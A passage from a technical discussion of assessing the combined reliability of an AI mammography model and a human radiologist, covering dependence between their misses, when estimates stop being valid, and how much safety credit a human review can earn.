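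A single β also fits two unlike channels badly. To reproduce the joint rate of 2.4% in the three-class example, both channels would have to share misses on 2.2% of all cancers, which is 38% of the model's misses but 29% of the person's.

The beta factor (β) and the THERP levels both replace the difficulty function with one number, which doesn't show which cases the channels miss. In the example, the model that is strong on the hard class has the same overall miss rate as the original. If the analyst kept the same β or THERP level, the predicted joint rate would stay at 2.4%, but the true rate is 0.34%. A change in the mix of cases causes a smaller error. If the share of hard cancers doubled to 10%, a β fixed at 38% of the model's misses would give a joint rate of 3.9%, compared with the true 4.5%.

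### When an estimate stops being valid

Each of these estimates applies only to the arrangement that produced the data. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after every correction and counting only the failure-free cases since then, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. Strigini and colleagues list other changes that affect a reader who uses a detection program, including a different mix of cases, readers of different ability, readers who learn the program's habits, and a retuned program. Even a change in film quality can alter how often the program fails.

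Estimates by class have the advantage that a change does not always make all of the evidence useless.

| Change | What to measure again | What the hospital can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model, or a new alarm threshold | The model's miss rate in each class | The person's miss rates, if people decide before seeing the output |
| New case mix | The share of each class | Both channels' miss rates, if cases within a class are equally hard |
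| New staff | The person's miss rate in each class | The model's miss rates |
| Output shown earlier or in a different form | The person's miss rates when the model is right and when it is wrong | The model's miss rates |

The conditions in the last column are hard to verify. Strigini and colleagues note that rates from one setting carry over to another if every case in a class has the same failure probabilities, but that this is often difficult to establish with confidence. For example, if a new scanner produces poorer images of small tumours, the old miss rates for the class "small tumours" no longer apply.

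A better model may make radiologists less attentive, and a large increase in the share of women with cancer may make them more alert. A hospital that reweights its old figures for the new case mix would miss such effects. Strigini and colleagues suggest estimating the likely range of these effects from research on how people behave in similar tasks, then calculating the joint rate at both ends of that range.

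A change in the display has the largest consequences. If radiologists start to see the model's output before deciding, the assessor can no longer multiply the two failure rates within each class. The assessor instead needs the two conditional rates of the sequential model, measured with the display the clinic will use.

Frequent model updates can make it impossible to finish collecting evidence on any one version while it is in service. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, there would be about 600 cancers and, at the example's rates, about 15 joint misses, some of which would be discovered only two or three years later. If the developer released a new model every year, each estimate would describe a model that the hospital no longer used. Keeping old mammograms with known outcomes helps, because the hospital can run every new version on them within days and combine the results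 with the recorded decisions of radiologists who worked without AI.

### How much credit to give a human check

A developer may argue that a person's review makes a less reliable model acceptable. Safety engineers have faced the same argument about adding a second program. The 1992 civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and colleagues describe let a company offer diverse software in place of some standard assurance practices, but only if it demonstrates the specific benefit it claims. Other standards of the time also left the burden of proof with the developer. By the same principle, a developer could claim no credit for human review until it had shown how many of the model's failures the reviewer catches.

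Several kinds of evidence could contribute to the estimate. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish differences in how people built the channels, differences in the resulting programs, and differences in when those programs fail. An example of the first kind is that a radiologist trained in hospitals while a model learned from labelled images. This makes different failures more plausible but does not show how much lower the joint rate will be. A count of the cases on which both failed is direct evidence of the joint rate.

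If the reviewer sees the trained model's answer, the safety case must also account for how a wrong answer influences the reviewer. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed a newer model of dependence between human actions that starts from this kind of influence. Analysts using it identify how the failure of one action changes the context of the next, and which specific mental errors that change makes more likely. It seems natural to extend this approach to a trained model's failure, since a missing prompt changes the context in which a radiologist examines a mammogram. The extension would not account for joint misses when the two decide separately, because the trained model's failure then changes nothing for the radiologist.

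A developer can also avoid the question of independence by claiming no credit for the second channel. Airbus did this with the diverse flight control software of its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. According to Littlewood and colleagues, certification did not rely on diversity, which was only an additional reason for confidence. In the three-class example, the corresponding claim is that the pair misses at most 5.8% of cancers, the miss rate of the model alone. This holds however strongly the two channels' misses are related, as long as the hospital acts on every alarm from the model. If the conference can dismiss those alarms, the hospital has to add the share of cancers dismissed this way to the 5.8%.
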